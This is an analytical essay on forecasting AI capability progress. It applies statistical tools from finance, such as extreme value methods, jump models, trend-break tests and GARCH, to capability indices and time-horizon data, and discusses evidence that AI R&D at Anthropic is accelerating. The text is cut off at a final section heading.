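AI models set records far more often than independent draws would. Ho and colleagues list the capabilities of 17 notable models, and nine of them set a record when taken in order of release. Independent draws would produce 3.4 records on average, and the chance of nine or more would be below one in a thousand. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since models often become notable by setting records.

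The website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, reports that the top ECI score has passed from one developer to another 12 times since GPT-4, so there have been at least 13 records. If scores were independent draws, it would take about 250,000 models to produce that many records on average, and 1,000 models would produce only seven or eight.

The obvious explanation is that the distribution of scores keeps moving up because newer models have better methods and more computing power. Epoch AI reported that this progress accelerated in 2024. A forecaster who fitted an extreme value distribution to the raw scores would mistake this progress for a series of lucky draws and expect records to become rarer.

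*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, notes that the ECI takes another maximum within each model, using its highest score on each benchmark across settings such as the level of thinking effort. Scores for one model in different settings are closer to repeated draws than scores for successive models are. But the number of settings varies between models, and a model tested in ten settings has more chances of a high score than one tested in two.

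Subtracting the trend from each score would help, just as dividing by volatility helps with share returns. The forecaster could then study how far models land above the trend. But the trend is fitted to the same few models, so a large jump would pull the line towards itself and look smaller than it was.

### A case where the method works

Extreme value methods have worked well on a different AI problem, where far more data is available. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while users will send it millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the small test to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour.

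For each query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even when this was tiny. They converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. If the scores have an exponential tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it. With 1,000 test queries, for example, the ten highest scores cover the top 1 per cent, and the extended line gives an estimate of the score that marks the top 0.001 per cent, roughly the worst query in 100,000.

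They tested this by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits the whole distribution instead of its tail, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the baseline.

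The gap was wider for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a fixed probability. The tail method's error was about 0.8 on the same scale, and the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4.0. Small errors in an extreme quantile become large errors in a frequency, so a method that is slightly wrong about the tail can be useless for forecasting frequencies.

Ten extremes were enough here, although ten were too few to estimate a tail index precisely in the earlier example. This is partly because Jones and colleagues assumed, on theoretical grounds, that the tail was exponential on their scale, and estimated only the line's slope and height rather than the tail's shape. They could also test this assumption by checking their forecasts against a large supply of similar queries. Chance still affected individual forecasts, and averaging forecasts over many random test sets halved the error when predicting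 frequencies.

They did not study what happens when later queries come from a different distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. With AI releases, the distribution normally changes, because developers build each model on the lessons of earlier ones, share methods and data with their rivals, and choose what to train for and when to publish. There is also only one history of AI progress, so nobody can draw a second set of releases to check whether the first was typical.

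Releases also vary, from small updates to larger versions of existing models to the few that introduce a new method. Pooling such different events can by itself create a fat tail. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) found that returns on 479 shares had moderate tails within the trading day, but adding overnight returns, which cover a much longer gap, made the tails extremely heavy. An AI forecaster who pools gains over a week with gains over five months could create a fat tail in the same way.

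### Borrowing jumps from other technologies

If AI has had too few jumps to study, a forecaster could use data on jumps in other technologies, much as banks with few losses use data on other firms' losses. The largest collection is the survey by AI Impacts, which covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century of progress, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. Because one event can affect several trends, these 63 events account for 88 discontinuities of ten years or more.

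Of the 88 jumps, 39 were longer than a century. If sizes follow a power law, each tenfold increase in size leaves 44 per cent of the cases, which implies a tail index of about 0.35. With an index that low, the average jump would be infinite. AI Impacts does not fit a tail.

The measure probably explains much of this. AI Impacts divides each advance by the earlier rate of progress, which produces enormous values in any field where that rate was close to zero, as it was for many old technologies. The speed of ships crossing the Atlantic increased slowly over the centuries, so the first telegraph cable counts as 2,085 years of progress. The AI frontier has been moving quickly, so an equally impressive advance would count as far fewer years.

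The sample is also selective, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The group warns that its data probably contain many small errors. The cases are not independent either, since Columbus's second voyage appears as a jump in passenger travel, message speed and the delivery of military payloads.

Even the basic rate depends on how the forecaster counts opportunities for a jump. Large robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of 0.001 per trend per year, but they made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. From GPT-4's release to December 2026, the yearly rate gives AI a 0.4 per cent chance of at least one such jump. The rate per data point, applied to 12 new frontier records, gives a 16 per cent chance. Records in ship size or building height were often decades apart, so a rate per record makes AI look risky mainly because AI sets records so often.

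Researchers also dispute whether the comparison is relevant. AI Impacts treats the survey as a starting point, to be adjusted with evidence specific to AI. Two of the survey's case studies concern AI, and neither contains a jump of even ten years. One covers the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covers AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

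People who expect smooth progress argue that valuable technologies attract competition, so someone usually builds a slightly worse version first. AI attracts huge investment, so on this view it should be less prone to jumps than ship size was. Others argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development. The survey cannot settle this, because none of its 38 trends is in a technology that does its own research.

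Peaks over threshold cannot estimate the smaller jumps that the survey leaves out, because the method models only jumps above its threshold.

### Deriving a fat tail from a threshold

Theory might supply a tail when there is too little data to estimate one. Perrier tries to derive it from the mathematics of sudden transitions. Suppose that a control parameter a of an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it, varies randomly. Below a critical value c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above c, the system moves to a new state x, and the loss grows with the size of x. Perrier argues that the loss then has a Pareto tail, and that the chance of an extreme loss is practically the chance that a exceeds c.

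The argument assumes that the loss x becomes infinite as a approaches c from above. Suppose x is proportional to (a − c)^(−q), with q positive. Then x exceeds a large value y only when a lies in a narrow band just above c, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/q). If a has a positive probability density there, the chance that it falls in the band is also proportional to y^(−1/q). The loss therefore has a Pareto tail with index 1/q, whatever the rest of a's distribution looks like.

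This supports the Pareto tail but not the whole theorem as Perrier states it. Perrier equates a large loss with a exceeding c by more than a small margin that shrinks to zero as the loss grows. The chance of that event rises towards the full chance of crossing c as the loss grows, but the chance of ever larger losses must fall to zero. In the diverging case, large losses occur when a is *within* the small margin. The chance of crossing c is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of an extreme loss, although keeping a well below c would still reduce the risk.

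Perrier's working example, called a fold, does not diverge. Its potential is x³ − ax, which has a stable state at x = √(a/3) when a is positive. When a is just above its critical value of zero, x is close to zero. A large x requires a large a, so any fat tail in the loss has to come from a. If the loss is proportional to x and a has a Pareto tail with an index of 3, the loss has an index of 6, which is a thinner tail than the one the forecaster assumed for a. If a is normally distributed, the loss has a thinner tail than a normal distribution.

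The diverging version is also hard to believe for AI, because it implies that the worst outcome occurs just past the critical point and that a system with much more computing power would do less harm. A more plausible transition would take the system to a large but finite level of capability. The distribution of outcomes would then have a lump of probability at that level instead of a Pareto tail, and the forecaster would again have to guess how high the level is and how likely the transition is in a given year.

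## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend

When a new model scores well above the trend, a safety team needs to know whether the score is a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because a faster trend may mean the team needs next year's safeguards this year. Finance has a standard model of jumps and well-tested methods for detecting both jumps and trend breaks, but most of these methods need far more data than is available for AI.

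### Merton's equation term by term

Merton's model describes the change in a share price S over a very short time dt:

dS/S = (μ − λk)dt + σdW + (Y − 1)dN

The left side is the proportional change in the price. On the right, μ is the expected rate of return and σ is the volatility. dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. Over time these draws add up to a continuous random walk called Brownian motion, and σdW is the diffusion term. dN is 1 if a jump occurs during dt and 0 otherwise. λ is the average number of jumps a year, and each jump multiplies the price by a random number Y. The average of Y − 1 is k, and subtracting λk keeps the overall expected return at μ. For example, if a share has two jumps a year that average −5 per cent, it must rise by an extra 10 per cent a year between jumps to compensate.

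Because a capability index already behaves like a logarithm, the equivalent for AI is a simple sum:

C(t) = C(0) + gt + σW(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

Here g is the rate of progress between jumps, N(t) is the number of jumps by time t, and each J is the size of one jump. The gain in a year has mean g + λE[J] and variance σ² + λE[J²], where E means the average. The diffusion term can lower C, so it is better to treat C as underlying capability than as the frontier, which cannot fall.

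Different combinations of these terms can produce the same mean and standard deviation but different chances of a large gain, so a forecaster who knows only the mean and standard deviation cannot tell which chance is right. In the earlier forecast, the yearly gain has a mean of 0.55 index units and a standard deviation of 0.25. Without jumps, the chance of a gain above 1.2 units is 0.5 per cent. If a jump of 0.4 units occurs once every five years on average, and g and σ are reduced to keep the mean and standard deviation the same, the chance rises to 1.7 per cent.

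Merton's model is a Lévy process. The gains of a Lévy process over separate periods are independent, and their distribution depends only on the length of the period. A theorem by Paul Lévy and Kiyosi Itô shows that every such process is the sum of a steady drift, a diffusion and jumps. The jumps can have any mixture of sizes, and the Lévy measure gives the expected number per year in each size range. A Lévy process cannot include a trend break, because a lasting change in drift would make the distribution of gains depend on the date.

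The economists Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé have built jumps into a theoretical model of investment in artificial general intelligence, but the model is not about measured capability.

### Gradualists, their opponents and fixed increments

People who debate how suddenly very powerful AI will arrive often divide into gradualists, who expect a recognisable run-up, and opponents who expect a leap. One attempt to formalise the debate assumes that both sides believe in a process driven by drift, diffusion and jumps, but disagree about when it will cross some threshold, such as AI that transforms the economy. Gradualists think that removing the jump term would not change the predicted dates much, while their opponents think the same of the diffusion term.

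This would explain why the two sides disagree about historical evidence. An analyst can estimate a diffusion's drift and volatility from ordinary past movements, but large, rare jumps leave few traces in past data, and a jump in one technology is little evidence about jumps in another. Gradualists therefore find the history of technology informative, and their opponents do not. An analyst can also hold that both diffusion and jumps matter, and predict ordinary progress from past data while expecting the trend to break upwards at some point.

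The formalisation is useful but rests on doubtful premises. If gains have the same distribution every year, the underlying rate of progress cannot change, yet the ECI frontier rose about 6 points a year in one period and 14 in another. A more general version allows trend breaks by letting the drift and the jumps depend on the current state of the world, including how capable AI already is. But the forecaster then needs to know how progress depends on that state, and there is even less data on this relationship than on capability itself.

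Jumps may also not be independent of each other. Once one company makes a breakthrough, its rivals know it is possible and often copy it, so one jump can make others more likely for a while.

The mapping also fits many gradualists badly. Someone who expects capability to rise smoothly but ever faster is relying on drift, not diffusion. On that view, progress could become too fast for a safety team to keep up with even without any jumps. The historical argument also doesn't follow from the mathematics, because even if ship sizes and AI capability both follow diffusions, the volatility of ship sizes is not evidence about the volatility of AI capability.

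### How analysts find jumps and breaks

Analysts detect jumps in share prices by comparing two measures of variation within a day. Realised variance is the sum of squared returns over short intervals, such as five minutes. Bipower variation, which Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Neil Shephard introduced in 2004, multiplies the absolute size of each return by that of the one before it, adds up the products and multiplies the total by π/2. Without jumps, the two measures are about equal. A jump adds its full square to realised variance, but bipower variation multiplies it only by the small returns on either side, so the jump raises realised variance more.

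A trading day of six and a half hours has 78 five-minute returns. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, realised variance and bipower variation should both come to about 0.78 squared percentage points. If one of the returns is instead a jump of 1 per cent, realised variance rises to about 1.77 and bipower variation only to about 1.00. With shorter intervals, the gap between them approaches the square of the jump.

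The method fails on AI data. For the six half-yearly gains in the ECI frontier given earlier, realised variance is 311 and bipower variation is 317, so the comparison shows no jump. If the forecaster first subtracts the average gain, the figures become 92 and 64, which suggests a jump. The average return over five minutes is too small to affect the result, but the average gain over six months can be large enough to reverse it. Measuring more often would not help. The frontier moves only when a developer releases a record-setting model, so at short intervals every movement looks like a jump.

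Tests for trend breaks need less data. Gregory Chow's test of 1960 compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date. If R₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, R₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of observations, the statistic is

F = ((R₁ − R₂)/2) / (R₂/(n − 4))

A large value means that two lines fit much better than one. The test assumes the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and reports the best will often find an apparent break in pure noise. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method searches for one or more breaks at unknown dates and sets higher thresholds to allow for the search. For a single break in a model with two coefficients, searching roughly doubles the threshold in the standard case.

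Forecasters can apply break tests to AI, but only roughly. The ECI frontier has 18 records, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Each is by definition higher than the last, so their errors are not independent, although both tests normally assume they are. A Chow test also does not distinguish a jump from a change of rate, because the two lines it fits can differ in height, slope or both.

### The reasoning models

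Ho and colleagues used an automatic search to find the break in April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement nearly doubled. Their program fits a line with one change of slope and raises an alarm if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. The measured ratio was 1.95, just under that threshold, so the program would not have raised an alarm for the best-known acceleration in the data.

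Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the method detects an acceleration by running it on simulated benchmark scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months if the acceleration applied to all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect.

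In simulations with no acceleration, the program raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. If a doubling has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the program always detects it, an alarm would be right only 23 per cent of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging cases that need further investigation. The simulated accelerations were changes of slope, so the results do not show how often the program would classify a one-off jump as a faster trend.

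Epoch AI's April 2026 study fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The lines could differ in height and in slope, which allowed for both a one-off jump and a faster trend. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

The study also tried five curves that speed up over time, from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Several of these also predicted well, so the study does not settle the shape of the speed-up. It also does not isolate the cause. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and let models use more computing power to answer each question.

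The 18 frontier records allow a more direct comparison of the shapes. (The fits below are an illustrative calculation on Epoch AI's published scores.)

| Shape fitted to the ECI frontier | Sum of squared errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 167 | 3.2 points |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope before and after | 133 | 3.0 points |
| Faster slope from about February 2024, no jump | 31 | 1.5 points |
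| Jump and faster slope in September 2024 | 19 | 1.2 points |

The Chow statistic for September 2024 is 53, far above the usual threshold of 3.7, so there is good evidence of a break even with dependent errors. A jump alone explains little of the break. The evidence for any jump is much weaker, because a change in slope with no jump fits almost as well, given that the scores are uncertain by about two points. The early slope also depends heavily on GPT-4, the only record before February 2024.

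Better evidence for a jump comes from models that never reached the frontier. Developers kept releasing models without reasoning training until early 2025. These serve as a rough control group, since developers had probably moved some of their effort to reasoning training. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for the others on the day OpenAI released o1-mini, and 8.3 points above it by the end of February 2025.

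These two lines may also explain why Ho and colleagues found a break in April, five months before the first reasoning model. A bent line whose segments have to meet can fit a sudden rise in September only by turning upwards earlier. Epoch's two lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024. The April break is therefore no reason to look for a cause in April.

A forecaster could have separated the two explanations as new records arrived, though not quickly. Suppose the forecaster had treated o1-mini as a pure jump of 4.0 points above the old trend and expected progress to continue at the old rate of 6.4 points a year. The forecast would have been too low by 4.4 points for o1 in December 2024 and by 4.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Since the error had stopped growing, two jumps with no change of rate would still have been a reasonable explanation that March. But the error grew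 to 6.6 points with o3 in April, 7.6 with GPT-5 in August and 14.7 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Repeated jumps could produce the same pattern, but by then a faster trend was a much simpler explanation. (This uses later scores and the old trend as Epoch now estimates it, so a forecaster at the time would have been less certain.)

The faster slope adds about 7.8 points a year to the old trend, so after about seven months it has added more than the 4.7-point jump. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was 18 points above the extended line for other models, and the jump accounted for only a quarter of that gap.

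### One point from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the company's own capability index, the AECI, to test for an acceleration. It splits Anthropic's record-setting models into earlier and later groups, fits a line to each, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

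The estimates differ so much because they all depend on one surprising score. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year when it released Opus 4.7. That excess must equal the jump plus the extra rate multiplied by the time since the rate changed. This gives one equation with at least two unknowns, so every row of this table fits Mythos Preview exactly.

| Explanation | Jump | New rate | Ratio to old rate | Excess over old trend a year later |
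|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 points | 13.6 a year | 1.0 | 5.8 points |
| Half jump, half faster rate since Opus 4.5 | 2.9 points | 21.5 a year | 1.6 | 13.7 points |
| Faster rate since Opus 4.5 | none | 29.4 a year | 2.2 | 21.6 points |
| Faster rate since Opus 4.6 | none | 48.3 a year | 3.6 | 40.5 points |

The ratios differ from Anthropic's because this calculation holds the old trend fixed and fits the new score exactly. A statistical test cannot distinguish between the rows because there are no later scores to check them against.

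The excess could also be partly error, since the score is imprecise and sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it is released. This second check is worth copying in forecasts, because a new record often looks surprising until it can be compared with later models.

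Time horizons can be even less informative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after that model. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of two months. But the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would give 6.4 hours, which is within the estimate's 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result is compatible with a jump, a faster trend or no change.

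Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. It was not a record, so it did not affect the slope ratio. Its score may be evidence for a one-off jump, since a company that had become twice as fast might be expected to improve all its models, but Opus 4.7 was also probably a smaller model. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. An unusually large model can put a company ahead of trend once, but the company cannot keep increasing model size at that pace.

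Todd considered that explanation and chance the most plausible, and suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. An outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale put Mythos Preview at about 161. That is only about 1.5 points above that day's trend of 159.5, so there was little to explain on that scale.

How long a forecaster must wait depends on the measurement error and the size of the change. Suppose the rate doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points if the errors are independent. The forecasts for a jump and for a faster trend, both fitted to the first surprising model, diverge by 14 points a year, so they differ by two standard errors after about five months. Several later models would shorten the wait if they were comparable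 in size and the benchmarks could still measure them.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The later scores came in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate is based on the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

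Unreleased models' scores are the main evidence against a one-off jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. But the unreleased models keep pulling away from the old trend, as reasoning models did from April 2025.

A jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Starting the faster rate ten weeks later, to allow time for a new model to affect research, gives 1.69. Using either figure instead of METR's 1.9 changes next month's forecast modestly but a forecast for several years substantially. Some of the new points may also be less informative than they seem. Two unreleased models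 have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are different stages of the same training run.

Anthropic's progress can accelerate without the whole frontier accelerating. When METR included all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier's rate did not double twice, because OpenAI led after the first break and Anthropic then caught up. On this reading, both breaks may reflect the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic got later than OpenAI.

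Public scores give this some support. On Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the second period ends in mid-August, because Anthropic had set no new record since June, so a rate that starts or ends on a record is likely to be misleading.

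The public frontier as a whole also showed no second acceleration that summer. By 13 August, the trend line had reached 164.5 points, but no model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5's 162.5. Two months without a record could be a normal gap between releases, and public scores exclude unreleased models.

Time horizons suggest a continuing speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, with no very large jumps that year. The current pace is 1.7 times that of 2024 but only 1.2 times that of early 2025. Either a gradual acceleration or a few separate breaks would produce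 figures like these.

Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. It could create a false jump only if it began partway through the series, as it might when the tasks change. METR's latest estimates, which reach 27 hours, come from a new and harder set of tasks.

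Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. As with Mythos Preview, this single high score could be a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

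In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that data on real work also show slower growth than benchmarks do. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap in level does not by itself disprove an acceleration, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

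Google DeepMind's report and METR's can both be right, because they cover different companies and use different indices. There is fairly strong evidence of a faster trend for Anthropic on well-specified tasks. A moderate speed-up across the frontier as a whole since late 2025 is plausible but much less certain.

A developer may have to act before such questions are settled. Anthropic has a policy threshold for AI that speeds up progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but its review appeared almost four months after that date, close to the waiting time calculated above.

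### How often jumps happen

To use Merton's model, a forecaster also needs the jump rate λ. Suppose that the arrival of reasoning models and Mythos Preview both count as jumps, which makes two in the nearly four years since GPT-4. The obvious estimate is one every two years. If jumps arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in a period of length T follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n jumps is

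e^(−λT)(λT)ⁿ/n!

Two jumps in four years give a central estimate of 0.5 a year for the jump rate λ, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.06 to 1.8, a thirtyfold range. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing two or more jumps in four years is 2.5 per cent, as is the chance of seeing two or fewer at the upper limit. The chance of at least one jump next year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 6 per cent at the lower limit, 39 per cent at the central estimate and 84 per cent at the upper limit.

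The count of two jumps is doubtful, because Mythos Preview may have been the start of a faster trend. If it was, only one jump remains and the interval for the rate becomes 0.006 to 1.4 jumps a year. The choice of period also biases the estimate, since people began to ask about jumps partly because they had just seen some. Waiting for more jumps would take too long. About 32 would be needed to narrow the interval until its top is only twice its bottom, which would take about 64 years at one jump every two years.

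If each jump adds 5 ECI points, roughly the size of each of the two candidate jumps on its own scale, jumps add an average of 0.3 points a year at the lowest rate and 9 at the highest. Their contribution to the standard deviation of the yearly gain ranges from 1.2 to 6.7 points. A forecaster who adds jumps to a trend must estimate that trend without the past jumps, because the frontier's average gain since GPT-4 already includes any that occurred. Adding new ones to that average would count jumps twice.

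Telling jumps apart from a trend matters less when jumps are frequent. Over several years, two 5-point jumps a year are hard to distinguish from an extra 10 points a year of steady progress. They would still differ over the six months between a developer's safety tests, when steady progress would add 5 points and jumps might add nothing or 10.

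## When the process being forecast changes

The estimate of one jump every two years is useful only if jumps are as likely in 2027 as they were in 2023. Forecasts based on a trend and the scatter around it depend on the same kind of stability. Financial analysts have methods that adjust risk estimates as markets change, but these methods rely on data from many calm and turbulent periods, whereas AI capability has followed a single upward path.

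### How analysts let volatility change

The standard method is GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's work. It forecasts each day's variance from the day before:

σ²ₜ = ω + αr²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁

Here σ²ₜ is the variance forecast for day t, rₜ₋₁ is the previous day's return minus the average return, and ω, α and β are constants that the analyst estimates from past data. A large return in either direction raises the next day's forecast, and β makes the increase fade slowly. The model reproduces the volatility clustering seen in share returns.

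If α + β is below 1, the forecast drifts back to a long-run variance of ω/(1 − α − β). Suppose α is 0.08, β is 0.90 and long-run volatility is 1 per cent a day, which makes ω 0.02. After a 5 per cent fall on an ordinary day, the volatility forecast rises to 1.7 per cent. The excess variance then shrinks by 2 per cent a day, so half of it is gone after 34 days.

A simpler method is to estimate volatility over a rolling window of, say, the latest 250 days, dropping the oldest day each time a new one arrives. Regime-switching models, which James Hamilton introduced to economics in 1989, let the market alternate between a few states, each with its own average return and volatility. If a calm state has a 1 per cent chance of ending each day, it lasts 100 days on average.

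GARCH needs a long-run level for volatility to return to, and a regime-switching model needs several visits to each state. These conditions hold for share prices but not for AI data. GARCH also models the wrong quantity. It lets the scatter around a stable average change, but the biggest change in the ECI was in its average growth rate, which rose from about 6 points a year to 14.

A regime-switching model could include both rates, but there is little evidence on how long the fast state lasts, because the frontier has changed from slow to fast only once and has never changed back. If the fast state had the same chance of ending each month, the 27 months since September 2024 would be compatible with any average length from nine months to forever. A model with two states also cannot forecast a third, faster one.

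Forecasters can at least try rolling windows. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated the doubling time of the time horizon over three periods. The last column below extends each trend for a year from METR's 5.3-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
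| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours |

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a recent doubling time of about 110 days, which is between the estimates from the two shorter windows. Nobody could have known in January which window's estimate would be closest.

A short window reacts quickly, but it also reacts to noise. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 hours at the 80th. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, though the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a harder set of tasks.

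### The failures of 2007 and 2008

In August 2007, several funds that used statistical models to trade shares lost heavily within a few days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the chance of such a loss on a given day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so we would not expect even one in the age of the universe, which is about 5 × 10¹² days.

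The figure shows that the model was wrong, not that Goldman Sachs was unlucky. If true volatility was ten times the estimate, the loss was only 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.6 per cent. A risk manager who had given this higher volatility a one in a million chance beforehand would, after a single such day, have found it about 10¹²⁹ times more likely than the original estimate being right. The funds had estimated volatility from a period in which they had not all tried to sell the same shares at once.

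Banks' value-at-risk models failed more slowly. UBS reported that its losses exceeded its one-day 99 per cent threshold 29 times in 2007 and 50 times in 2008. Two or three times a year would have been normal. If a bank used five years of data at the start of 2008, only about five of the sixty months were turbulent. A GARCH model would have adapted faster, but only after the first large losses.

### The peso problem

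Economists call a real risk that is missing from the sample a peso problem. From 1954 to August 1976, Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. Mexico then let the peso float, and it quickly lost more than a third of its value. An economist who studied only the years of the fixed rate might have concluded that investors were wrong to demand the extra interest.

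Such a risk can stay hidden for a long time. If the peso had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 40 per cent of its value, about 2 percentage points of extra interest would have been fair compensation. There would still have been a 32 per cent chance of 22 years without a devaluation.

AI forecasts have peso problems in both directions. Since GPT-4, AI has not taken over all of AI research, and no war or law has cut off the supply of advanced chips. An event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year would have had an 82 per cent chance of not happening in that period, so the absence of either one is very weak evidence that it won't happen.

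### What could change the pace of AI progress

Past scores can't reveal such risks, so some forecasters model the causes of progress instead. One cause is training compute, the computing power developers use to build a model. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, cites an estimate that training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year. Keeping that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so this source of progress will probably weaken.

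Scaling up reinforcement learning can temporarily speed up progress. If it starts at 1 per cent of the computing power used for the rest of training, developers can increase it tenfold twice before it equals the rest. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The computing power a model uses to answer a question, called inference compute, has a similar limit, because users will stop paying for longer answers when the improvement no longer justifies the cost.

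Knowing these limits has not made the timing easy to forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that reinforcement learning would run into its limit in 2026 or 2027 and included a scenario where the seven-month doubling time returned by the end of 2026. By November there was no sign of this. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an unexpected speedup instead, with a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning bringing eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours by METR's method at the time.

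The remaining driver is AI that does AI research. It differs from the others because its output, better AI, is also one of its inputs.

### A forecast that progress would level off

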